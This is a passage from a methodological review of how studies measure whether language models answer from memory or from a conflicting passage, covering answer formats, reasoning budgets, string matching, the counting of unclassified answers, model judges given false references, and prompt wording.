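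Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on three sets of conflicts. They turned one set, Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA, into a choice between two options. The other two kept the longer option lists of their original exam questions. The models read a passage supporting a wrong answer, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and then gave the letter of their chosen option.

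When the list has only two options, an "other" answer can only be a missing or unreadable letter, but with a longer list it can also be a third option.

In the two-option set, the parametric answer is always A and the contextual answer is always B. If a model chose A on 10% of items regardless of the content, all of those choices would count as answers from memory. The closed-book probe can't detect this bias because its correct answer is also always A, so a model that always answered A would score 100%. Nothing suggests that these five models always answer A, but the probe would miss a smaller bias too. Swapping the options on half the items would split such choices evenly between memory and context.

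*MWE-ECL* (2026) balances its labels in this way. It tests whether earlier text changes how a model interprets an expression that can be literal or figurative. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the relevant evidence 98.9% of the time but chose the sense supported by that evidence in only 80.6% of 175 conflicts. The gap remained when the researchers compared items with the options in the same order. These conflicts concern word meaning rather than remembered facts, but the result shows that a model can find the evidence and still not choose the contextual answer.

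Scoring only the letter also ignores what the model wrote about the conflict. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the models chose the contextual answer in most cases on every set except one whose passages openly contradicted the facts. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. Models that mentioned one were much more likely to keep the parametric answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes noted the conflict and still chose the contextual answer. Scoring by letter treats that response the same as one that accepts the passage without comment.

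Luo and colleagues also placed similar conflicting documents in open-ended tasks. In one, the document recommends draining the space around the lung of a man with a stab wound, when the right treatment is to drain fluid from around his heart. The user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol with this text. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out such requests and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. With only two options to choose from, both models could have picked the same answer despite this difference.

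Luo and colleagues come close to comparing formats on the same conflicts, but in the open tasks they scored whether the model complied, noted the conflict or corrected the claim, and did not count parametric and contextual answers. None of the studies discussed here measures how often models give each kind of answer on the same conflict items, once with lettered options and once in free text, so the size of the effect of format remains unknown.

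Work without conflicts gives reason to expect one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They count a format as solved if the model gets at least two of the three wordings right, and they define robustness as

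questions solved in all four formats / questions solved in at least one

GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% of the questions in all four formats. Training on all four formats raised that share to 19.6% and improved the robustness ratio, which leaves out questions the model failed in every format, by 35% in relative terms. Training on multiple-choice questions alone brought little benefit and could make the model less consistent. The formats are also scored differently. Software usually extracts the answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions, whereas three language models judge the other two formats by majority vote.

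In a conflict study, a multiple-choice probe and an open probe will therefore probably admit different facts. A model that recognizes Warsaw in a list but can't produce it would pass the first and fail the second. If the conflict test then uses free text, the model may give few parametric answers because it can't produce them without options, regardless of the document. Even Luo and colleagues, who use options throughout, ask for only a letter in the probe but for a justification before the answer in the conflict test.

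The answer format can also reverse a comparison between conditions. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) measured how much harder questions become when the surrounding material is easy to confuse with the relevant facts. This penalty was 14 points larger for questions that need two facts than for those that need one under multiple choice, but 5 points smaller with free-form answers. The paper reports both results without choosing between them.

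The direction of a format effect may be hard to predict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier work on opinion questions and reports conflicting results. In one study, models' choices moved closer to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences became stronger when the researchers removed the options. Opinions have no memorized right answer, so these results are only loosely comparable to tests of whether models answer from memory or from context.

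### Ten tokens or a thousand

The ten-token limit in the 31-model study can cut a reasoning model off in the middle of its first sentence. If the output stops at "The prompt says London, but Poland's capital is", a search for London and Warsaw finds only London and counts the answer as contextual, even though the next word would have been Warsaw.

Fouilhé and colleagues also left out the special markers that normally surround a user's message, so that all 31 models would receive the same text. Under these conditions, the share of parametric answers about capitals was on average 13.8 points lower for the reasoning versions of Ministral-3 than for the base versions, and 41.4 points higher for the instruction-tuned versions. These figures are for the models' immediate completions, and the reasoning versions might behave differently after they have reasoned.

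Candidate scoring avoids the cut-off, which the paper presents as an advantage. But the method scores each city as the first thing the model writes. If the model would normally reason first, these scores don't measure which city it would give at the end.

Paraselli and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on conflict items. Their standard prompt asked for an answer of one to three words, and a second prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of parametric answers when the prompt named the subject in words and when it showed the subject in a picture.

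| Model | Named: direct → with reasoning | Pictured: direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% → 15% | 36% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% → 15% | 32% → 31% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32% → 3% | 62% → 33% |

Reasoning raised Gemma's rate of parametric answers for named subjects by almost 11 points and lowered Ministral's by almost 30. As a result, Ministral relied on memory more than Gemma when the models answered directly, but less when they reasoned first. A study that used only one of the two prompts would therefore have reached a conclusion about which model follows the text that the other prompt would have reversed. The paper reports only the parametric rate for this test, so it is unclear whether Ministral's lost parametric answers became contextual or "other" answers.

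Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, varied the amount of reasoning instead of switching it on or off. They gave models statements that ranked familiar things, such as American states by population, and asked which of two ranked higher. In one condition, the statements reversed the real order. Each statement compared two items next to each other in the ranking, so the models had to link several statements to compare items further apart.

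Without reasoning, the models relied on what they had learned. In 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a type of ranking, they were more accurate when the statements matched the real order than when the statements reversed it. The effect was larger for rankings the model had learned better. With up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, agreement with the reversed statements rose in 98 of the 110 combinations, and the models needed more tokens for pairs further apart in the ranking. The paper's curves plot the best accuracy reached at or below each token budget, so they can't show whether longer reasoning ever made a model less accurate.

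An experiment on Qwen3-32B suggests that answering from memory and answering from context depend on partly separate mechanisms. Erasing the direction in the model's activations that encodes the real ranking made the model worse at answering from memory, but not at answering from the statements after reasoning. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the statements had roughly the opposite effect.

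These results don't transfer directly to the question about Poland. In the ranking task, the model has to work out the contextual answer, and without reasoning it may fail to do so even if it relies on the statements. "The capital of Poland is London" gives the contextual answer outright, so extra reasoning could just as well lead the model to correct the mistake and answer "Warsaw". This may partly explain why reasoning had such mixed effects in the study by Paraselli and colleagues. Settling this would require varying the reasoning budget on simple factual conflicts, which neither study does.

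A model given a fixed budget may use different amounts of it in different conditions. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models write different amounts of reasoning on the same mathematics problem depending on what else is in the prompt, even when the extra text is irrelevant. The models mostly dismissed that text in a brief remark and continued with the problem. If a long document shortens the reasoning in a conflict test, the long-document and short-document conditions differ in both the evidence and the amount of reasoning.

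Results also depend on which part of the response counts as the answer. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification meant for the user, while Claude did the reverse. Reasoning about a conflict will often mention both answers, so a search of the whole text can find both London and Warsaw even when the response clearly settles on one. Reading only the final answer avoids this problem, provided the model reached one. Reporting how many responses hit the token limit lets readers distinguish unfinished responses from those that gave some third answer.

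## Matching answers, counting the rest and using model judges

Most conflict studies sort answers into parametric, contextual and other by matching text strings or by using a second language model as a judge. Both methods misclassify some answers, and some of these errors favour one source over the other.

### How string matching misfiles answers

The strictest rule is exact match, which *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) defines as requiring the response to be identical to one of the reference answers. Software normally lowercases both texts and removes punctuation and articles before comparing them, but equivalent answers can still fail to match. In *Quasar* (2017), a collection of questions for testing systems that search and read, human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

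Exact match fails when an answer contains extra words. "It is London" does not match "London", so a contextual answer is counted as "other". When Sok and colleagues re-scored their first-token experiment by exact match, the scores fell below those from a model judge for this reason. In a conflict test, exact match may also undercount parametric answers more than contextual ones, because a model that takes its answer from the document can copy the expected wording, while a model that answers from memory may write "Warszawa" instead of "Warsaw".

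Substring match accepts any response that contains the reference, including "It is London", but ignores the rest of the response. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) edit a model's internal activations to push it towards one source, and sort the answers into four classes: parametric only, contextual only, both and neither. One response about the Ninja Turtles reads "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999", where 1999 is the document's false date. A human reader would call that parametric, but the software finds both years and classifies it as "both". Yu and colleagues' rule would classify it as contextual, because it counts any sentence that contains the contextual answer.

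Responses that match both the parametric and the contextual answer can be common. Lou and colleagues checked their matching on 100 outputs from each of four datasets, and on three of the datasets it classified 23 to 34 of the 100 as "both". On ParaConflict, 57 were parametric only, 9 contextual only and 34 both. The contextual rate is therefore 9% or 43%, depending on whether "both" counts as contextual.

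A model judge that did not see the software's labels produced similar totals for ParaConflict (59, 10 and 30, with one "neither"). But totals can be similar even when the judge and the software disagree about individual responses, because opposite disagreements cancel out. On MacNoise, another set, the judge labeled 8 of the 100 outputs "both" and the software labeled only 1 that way, so at least 7 outputs must have received different labels.

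Substring matching can also find an answer inside another word or number, such as "Oman" in "Romania" or 23 in 2023. If the answer is Oman in the document and Romania in the model's memory, every parametric answer will appear to contain both.

A minimum word length prevents some of these accidents but causes others. Jeripity Venkata matches only words of at least six characters and acknowledges that this can miss short surnames. "Nolan" has five letters, so an answer that gives only the director's surname would be classed as "neither", and the rule, read literally, could never match "Ang Lee". Each miss raises the contextual share if the short name is the parametric answer and lowers it if the short name is the contextual answer.

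Alias lists, which let "PSG" count as "Paris Saint-Germain", fix many of the misses if the lists are complete and unambiguous. A missing alias still turns a good answer into an "other" answer, and an ambiguous one such as "Washington" could match a president, a state or a city. The parametric and contextual answers each need a list. In Lou and colleagues' rules as written, a parametric answer can match through an alias, but the rule for contextual answers doesn't mention aliases. If the document said "the Netherlands" and the model answered "Holland", that response would count as neither parametric nor contextual.

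Token overlap, the word-based F1 that Zhou and colleagues use, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

and software takes the best score over all the reference answers. Without its article, "The capital of Poland is London" has five words and shares one with "London", so it scores 2/6 = 0.33. "New Delhi" scores 2/4 = 0.50 against "New York". A threshold of 0.4 would therefore reject the right sentence and accept the wrong city. Negation makes no difference to the score either: "The capital is Warsaw, not London" gets 0.33 against both cities.

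### Where the other answers go

Suppose a model gives 50 contextual answers, 25 parametric ones and 25 others. The published rates then depend on how the researcher counts the last 25.

| Treatment of the 25 others | Contextual | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as a separate class | 50% | 25% |
| Leave out | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Count as parametric | 50% | 50% |
| Count as contextual | 75% | 25% |

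Each row can be defended. Someone who wants to know how often a model resists a false document might reasonably count a refusal as resistance, which gives the third row. But two papers could report "parametric: 50%" and "parametric: 25%" for identical responses.

Reporting bounds avoids this choice. With N responses in total, the contextual rate lies between C/N and (C + O)/N, and the parametric rate between P/N and (P + O)/N. In this example, the contextual rate is between 50% and 75%, and the parametric rate is between 25% and 50%. Both ranges are O/N wide, so they widen as the share of other answers grows.

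The ranges can often be narrower, because refusals and third cities belong in the "other" class and only responses that the scoring couldn't classify are in doubt. If 15 of the 25 were refusals or third cities and 10 named both answers, the contextual range would shrink to 50%–60% and the parametric range to 25%–35%. If a paper reports C, P, refusals, third answers and "both" as separate counts, readers can compute whichever rate they need.

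Such bounds assume that the 50 and the 25 are correct. They don't account for misclassified answers, such as "Warsaw, not London" when the software has counted it as contextual. They also leave out sampling error, which adds about ten percentage points in either direction for a rate of 50% on 100 items.

In Jeripity Venkata's multi-turn test, a model first answered the question and then received a second message containing a sentence that contradicted its answer. DeepSeek V3 followed that sentence 53.4% of the time, gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, and gave the parametric answer the remaining 21.1% of the time. Depending on how the "neither" responses are classified, its contextual share is between 53.4% and 78.9% and its parametric share is between 21.1% and 46.6%. The other four models gave neither answer in only 0.7% to 5.9% of responses.

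Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 72.5% of the time in the same test, 19 points more than DeepSeek. Leaving out the other answers raises DeepSeek to 71.7% and Llama to between 73% and 77%, which removes most of the difference.

The paper's main claim is that models keep their own answer more often when the fact is well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Jeripity Venkata tested whether this link depends on how the "neither" responses are counted, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

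| Model | Left out | Third class | Counted as parametric | Counted as contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 |

The link is statistically significant under all four treatments for every model except Gemini. Gemini followed the document 96% of the time, leaving only about 18 of some 444 responses in the other two classes, so relabelling a few responses can change whether its result is significant.

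The lower values in the "third class" column mostly result from the formula for V. V is the square root of χ²/(n × m), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from no association, n is the number of responses, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With three levels of popularity, adding a third outcome raises m from 1 to 2, which by itself divides V by about 1.4. DeepSeek's V drops from 0.32 to 0.17 for a different reason, which is that its "neither" responses were spread about evenly over obscure and famous facts, so counting them as parametric weakens the association.

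### When the reference answer is false

A model judge can avoid many of the string-matching errors. It compares the response with a reference answer, given the question, and decides whether they agree. It can recognize that "Warszawa" is Warsaw and that "not London" rejects London. Paraselli and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge to classify answers as parametric, contextual or neither, with instructions to go by meaning rather than exact wording.

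In a conflict test, however, the contextual answer is usually false by design. A judge given "London" as the reference answer for the capital of Poland has learned in training that the answer is Warsaw, so it faces the same kind of conflict between prompt and weights that the study is trying to measure. If the judge relies on its training, it will mark "London" as wrong even though the response matches the reference, and the study will undercount contextual answers.

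Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 13 judges in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026). They used about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open (Google searches), PopQA (facts about named things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change). For each question, they had the true reference and a false replacement. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and one giving the false answer, and people checked the results. Every judge saw all four pairings of reference and sentence. Judges were supposed to accept a sentence that matched the reference they were given and reject one that didn't, whether or not the reference was true.

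There were several kinds of false reference. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about the number of University of California campuses had the reference 126 instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if none of the 13 judges considered it correct.

The table shows what selected judges did after a random swap, when the reference was false.

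| Judge | Accepted the matching false answer: NQ-Open / SciQ | Rejected the true answer: NQ-Open / SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% / 14.0% | 91.7% / 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% / 32.1% | 91.8% / 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% / 40.4% | 72.2% / 48.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% / 30.3% | 74.1% / 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% / 14.7% | 88.7% / 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 96.2% / 92.7% | 70.7% / 24.0% |
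| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% / 94.4% | 83.6% / 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% / 98.8% | 92.6% / 91.8% |

On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy over both kinds of sentence was 96.5% with the true references. With the false ones, it accepted barely a quarter of the matching answers, and its accuracy fell to about 59%. A perfect judge would score 100% with either set of references, and a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

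The right-hand column shows a second error, which is accepting true answers that do not match the reference. On SciQ, the small Qwen reasoning model accepted nearly all the matching false answers but rejected only 24% of the true answers that did not match. In both errors, the judge appears to be grading for truth as well as for agreement with the reference. The first error leaves contextual answers out of the count, while the second would count parametric answers as contextual, so a judge's bias need not favour memory.

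One control suggests that the judges' own knowledge is the most likely cause of the gap in accuracy between original and replaced references. For questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference, Lee and colleagues made the judge's own answer the new reference. The gap almost vanished, so the judges could follow the procedure as long as the reference didn't contradict them. Consistent with this explanation, the gap was larger when the false name belonged to a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly.

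GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the matching answers on NQ-Open after plausible swaps, but 26.8% after random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model reacts more strongly to an absurd reference. This difference is relevant to conflict studies that build documents by entity substitution, because their replacement names are often random too.

Prompting helped only partly. On random swaps in NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy gap was 37.3 points with a standard prompt and 22.5 with an explicit instruction to go by the reference alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap to 40.3, although it narrowed the gap on plausible swaps from 13.0 to 8.1. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge had explicitly rejected the reference. In one, the reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main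 enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the judge marked the response wrong on the grounds that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation of model judges, and finds no steady improvement with size. But in its results, models trained to reason were less affected. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and on NQ-Open the gap for Qwen-3-30B was 28.9 points in the ordinary version and 7.2 in the reasoning version. The problem is therefore much smaller with a good recent judge, but researchers still use older and smaller ones. The conflict study by Paraselli and colleagues, from September 2026, used a judge closely related to the Llama-3.1-8B in the table.

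The error could be large enough to reverse a finding. If GPT-4o scored the 100 responses from the earlier example and accepted contextual answers at the same rate as on random swaps, it would count only about 13 of the 50, and the tested model would appear to ignore documents. At the rate for plausible swaps, it would count about 36.

The wording of the judge's task probably also matters. Lee and colleagues asked whether a response was correct, which invites the judge to check it against the facts. Paraselli and colleagues asked which of two answers a response supported, a question the judge can answer without endorsing either. The second question may well reduce the conflict, but neither paper compares the two.

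### Agreement with people and between judges

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people. Simple percentages can mislead here, because two raters who mostly use the same label will often agree by accident. Cohen's κ corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. κ is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

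Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two human annotators label 50 free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect against a reference. The average κ was 0.79 between the judge and a human, and 0.90 between the two humans. Where the judge disagreed with the humans, the researchers found that it tended to rely on its own knowledge.

In their example, the question is whether a toothache can be treated at home. The passage says yes and recommends sandpaper for the decayed part of the tooth and motor oil for the pain. The tested model repeated this advice, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o marked the response as incorrect because the methods were dangerous, though it noted that the response said home treatment was possible. Sun and colleagues' final judge prompt instructs the judge not to fact-check, and to accept false details if the main answer is right. The case differs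 a little from those in the study by Lee and colleagues because the judge rejected the rest of the response, not the reference answer.

Fifty examples are too few to estimate the difference precisely. If chance agreement was around 40%, a κ of 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, a range that includes 0.90. The researchers still considered the problem serious enough to change most of their main tasks from free text to multiple choice.

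Other checks have had better results. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 Gemini-2.5-Flash verdicts that found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%.

The highest agreement figures come from Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, a set of questions about news events with true and false passages. Gemini-3-Flash labelled each response as giving the true answer or the planted false one, abstaining, or being wrong in some other way. GPT-5.1 then labelled 200 of the same responses, 50 from each of Gemini's classes, and the two models agreed on 184 (92%). Because Gemini's labels were split evenly among four classes, chance agreement was 25%, and κ = (0.92 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.893.

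Agreement was 99.4% on a further 6,314 responses. Nearly all of those responses gave the planted answer, so chance agreement was about 90%, and κ was 0.943. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that a dominant class like this makes judges look more consistent than they are.

Ten of the 16 disagreements in the smaller sample were over responses that Gemini had labelled "wrong", the residual class. GPT-5.1 labelled seven of those as the true answer and three as the planted one. These judges therefore agreed least on the class that also produces the widest bounds. Adding a "both" or "conflicting" label may not help much, because judges sometimes avoid such labels. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges checking claims against mixed evidence often chose one side even though they could have answered "conflicting", and many had listed the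 opposing evidence themselves.

Lai and Huang's instructions may partly explain the high agreement. They give the judge both answers and label the planted one as false, so the judge can record that a response adopted it without marking it as correct. But κ measures only how well the two judges agree with each other. Lai and Huang collected no human labels and acknowledge that both judges may share systematic errors. For example, if the planted answer is "London" and both judges reject a response of "London" because the capital of Poland is Warsaw, they agree perfectly but have both missed the match.

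Language models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If the models' errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

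Better judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. None of these experiments used deliberately false references. A conflict test could plausibly increase the overlap, because capable judges will mostly have learned the same facts and so reject the same references.

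The judge may also make the same errors as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges without a reliable reference accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and so overrated weaker models, especially those from their own family. Supplying a reference should limit this problem, but only if the judge follows the reference.

A more direct check is to give the judge responses whose class is already known, as Lee and colleagues did. Let a be the share of true contextual answers that the judge accepts as contextual, and b the share of all other responses that it wrongly accepts. If the real context-following rate is c, the judge will report

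reported rate = a × c + b × (1 − c), so c = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

For GPT-4o on plausible swaps in NQ-Open, a was 0.712 and b about 0.034, so a reported rate of 37.3% would correspond to a real rate of 50%. The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on real responses as on the test sentences, but refusals or hedged answers might well have a different b. A second judge with the same a and b would also report 37.3%, so high agreement between the two would not reveal that the figure was 13 points too low.

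## Prompt wording and the construction of the conflict

Two of the best-known papers on context-memory conflict seem to contradict each other, partly because the two teams built their conflicts in different ways. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often kept a remembered answer after the passage had changed. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that chat models nearly always followed a contradicting passage.

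### Swapped names and written passages

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an early text-generating model, separately on different sets of questions, then swapped the names in the passages. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. The model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions, and up to 75% of the time when trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

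Much of this "memory" came from the fine-tuning. The parametric share was 27.1% when the answer to a test question also appeared in the Natural Questions training set, and 1.5% when it didn't. Models also relied more on memory if they had trained on poorly matched passages, presumably because those passages often lacked the answer.

Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of conflict on the same models. The models often kept their own answers when names in the passage had been swapped, even though the prompt told them to use the passage. They mostly switched when ChatGPT had written passages to support the contrary answer. When the prompt contained two such passages, the parametric share on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM2.

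Jeripity Venkata summarizes the disagreement as 47% reliance on memory in the older paper against 96% context-following in the newer one. Neither figure describes the original results well. The closest match for the first is 47.5%, the share of 40 sampled "other" answers that the T5 model had made up. The second is consistent with ChatGPT answering from memory 3.7% of the time, but that result is for only one of eight models, when given two contrary passages.

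The papers also differ in their models, how they selected questions and their answer format, which was free text in one and multiple choice in the other, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of coherence. The comparison within the newer paper is better evidence because it used the same models throughout.

Even coherent passages lost much of their influence when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the remembered answer. GPT-4's parametric share was 8.9% with two contrary passages and 65.4% with one passage on each side. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama2-7B's share was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second, whereas GPT-4's hardly changed.

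### Longer passages, repetition and filler

Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens on 2,146 items, covering capitals, authors and four other kinds of fact. The rate of contextual answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%, while the GPT-2 models had little room to rise because they were already between 88% and 94%. The number of models that followed the context at least 90% of the time rose from three to 27, so most of them would have looked nearly identical in a study that used only passages.

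A written passage is more coherent than a single sentence, but also longer, and it often repeats the claim. Repetition alone has a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false sentence twice, every Pythia model preferred the contextual answer on 85% to 97% of items. Pythia-2.8B had preferred it on only 29% when the sentence was stated once. Sun and colleagues compared passages that explained why the contrary answer was right with passages that repeated the same text to about the same length. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition helped about as much as the explanation, or more.

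Unrelated text can also change the result. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. The share of contextual answers rose from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B and by 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 points for the 3B base version of Ministral-3. The supporting passage, by contrast, raised the share for every model, so its length alone can't explain its effect.

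The position of the filler also mattered. Pythia-2.8B's rate was 93% when the plant-cell text came after the false sentence and 41% when it came before. This is surprising, because in the second case the false sentence is right next to the question, where one would expect it to have the most influence.

In one variant, the researchers changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* the false city, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-12B then preferred the false city on 9% of items, down from 51%, but Pythia-160M preferred it on 97%, slightly more than before. The smallest model seems to favour whichever city the prompt mentions, so its high context-following rate does not show that it accepted the statement.

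### Five ways to ask for a capital

Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the false sentence fixed and changed only the words after it. Besides the standard question, "What is the capital of Poland?", they used four unfinished statements for the model to complete:

- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B gave the parametric answer 0% of the time after the standard question, 71% after the plain statement and 95% after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% after the question to 95% after "Of course". With the standard question alone, both models would have seemed to ignore their memory almost entirely. (The abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording, but the results show 95.)

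Some models are less sensitive to wording than others. The gap between the highest and lowest parametric rates across the five wordings was 7 to 16 points for the GPT-2 models. For Pythia, it grew from 23 points in the 160M model to 90 in the 12B model. The gap was also large for Qwen3-Base-8B (92 points) and the 14B reasoning version of Ministral-3 (82 points).

The paper does not establish why the wording matters so much. One possible reason is that the models received these prompts as plain text to complete, not as chat messages. A writer who has just stated that the capital is London would have little reason to start the same sentence again except to end it differently, and "Of course" sounds even more like the start of a correction. If so, the parametric answers partly reflect what usually follows these openings in ordinary text.

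The template experiment also appears to have used candidate scoring, which records only which of the two cities has the higher probability, so the jump from 0% to 95% doesn't show how much the probabilities changed.

### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata also tested the five models with only one false sentence before each question. The table compares the context-following rates from this test with those from the two tests described earlier. In one of those, the prompt reminded the model of its closed-book answer, and in the two-turn version, the prompt showed that answer as the model's own reply. The first column averages the paper's results for obscure, moderately known and well-known facts.

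| Model | False sentence alone | Reminder in the same message | After the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, most of the drop appears only when the earlier answer is presented as the model's own reply. A researcher who used only the reminder would have concluded that GPT-5.5 almost never keeps its earlier answer. DeepSeek appears to have the largest drop, but only part of it is a return to answering from memory, because about a quarter of its two-turn responses gave neither answer.

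Well-known facts account for much of the change. With the false sentence alone, Claude followed it for 100% of the facts in the most obscure third and 98.7% of those in the best-known third. In the two-turn version, the rates were 95.3% and 71.7% for Claude, and 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, which overstates how often the model follows a false document about a famous film.

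Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the last two columns to the structure of the conversation alone. But the two-turn prompt also changes the wording, introducing the false sentence with "New source disagrees." A model may become more cautious when it is told of a disagreement, whether or not its own answer is in the conversation. Separating the two explanations would require a two-turn prompt without that remark.

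### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata tested source instructions on 100 items. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five chose the document's answer 100% of the time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they chose that answer between 6% and 71% of the time.

Those percentages exclude other answers. The paper also breaks down the results by how well known the fact is, and the rates in that breakdown are lower. The two sets of figures agree exactly if the breakdown includes the other answers, which makes it possible to calculate their number under the own-knowledge instruction.

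| Model | Contextual, other answers left out | Contextual, all 100 responses | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6% | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63% | 11 |

Gemini rejected the document's answer 94 times but gave the parametric answer only 45 times. The paper reports that Claude returned to its trained answer 92.4% of the time, which comes to 61 of 100 responses. Some of the other answers may be remembered names too short for the paper's matching rule. Even so, an instruction that stops a model from following a document doesn't necessarily make it give the answer it remembers.

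The results show that a model that follows the document by default can still disregard it when instructed. In the two-turn test, Gemini followed the false sentence on 96% of items, more than any other model, but it rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge.

### Checking a passage and giving it priority

Instructions can combine several requests, and Lai and Huang separate two of them in FutureBench. Each of its 3,629 questions comes with a true passage, a passage with a planted false answer, and a passage that lacks the answer. Every prompt uses the same questions and passages, so the researchers can track each item across prompts.

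The baseline prompt lets the model use both its memory and the passage, and tells it to give the answer it believes when they conflict. A second prompt, called Verify, asks the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its answer primarily on the passage. If the passage fails the check, the model should abstain.

For two prompts tested on the same N items, the change in the rate of planted answers, in percentage points, is

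Δ = 100 × (b − c) / N

where b is the number of items on which the model gives the planted answer only under the second prompt, and c is the number on which it does so only under the first. Items with the same outcome under both prompts cancel out.

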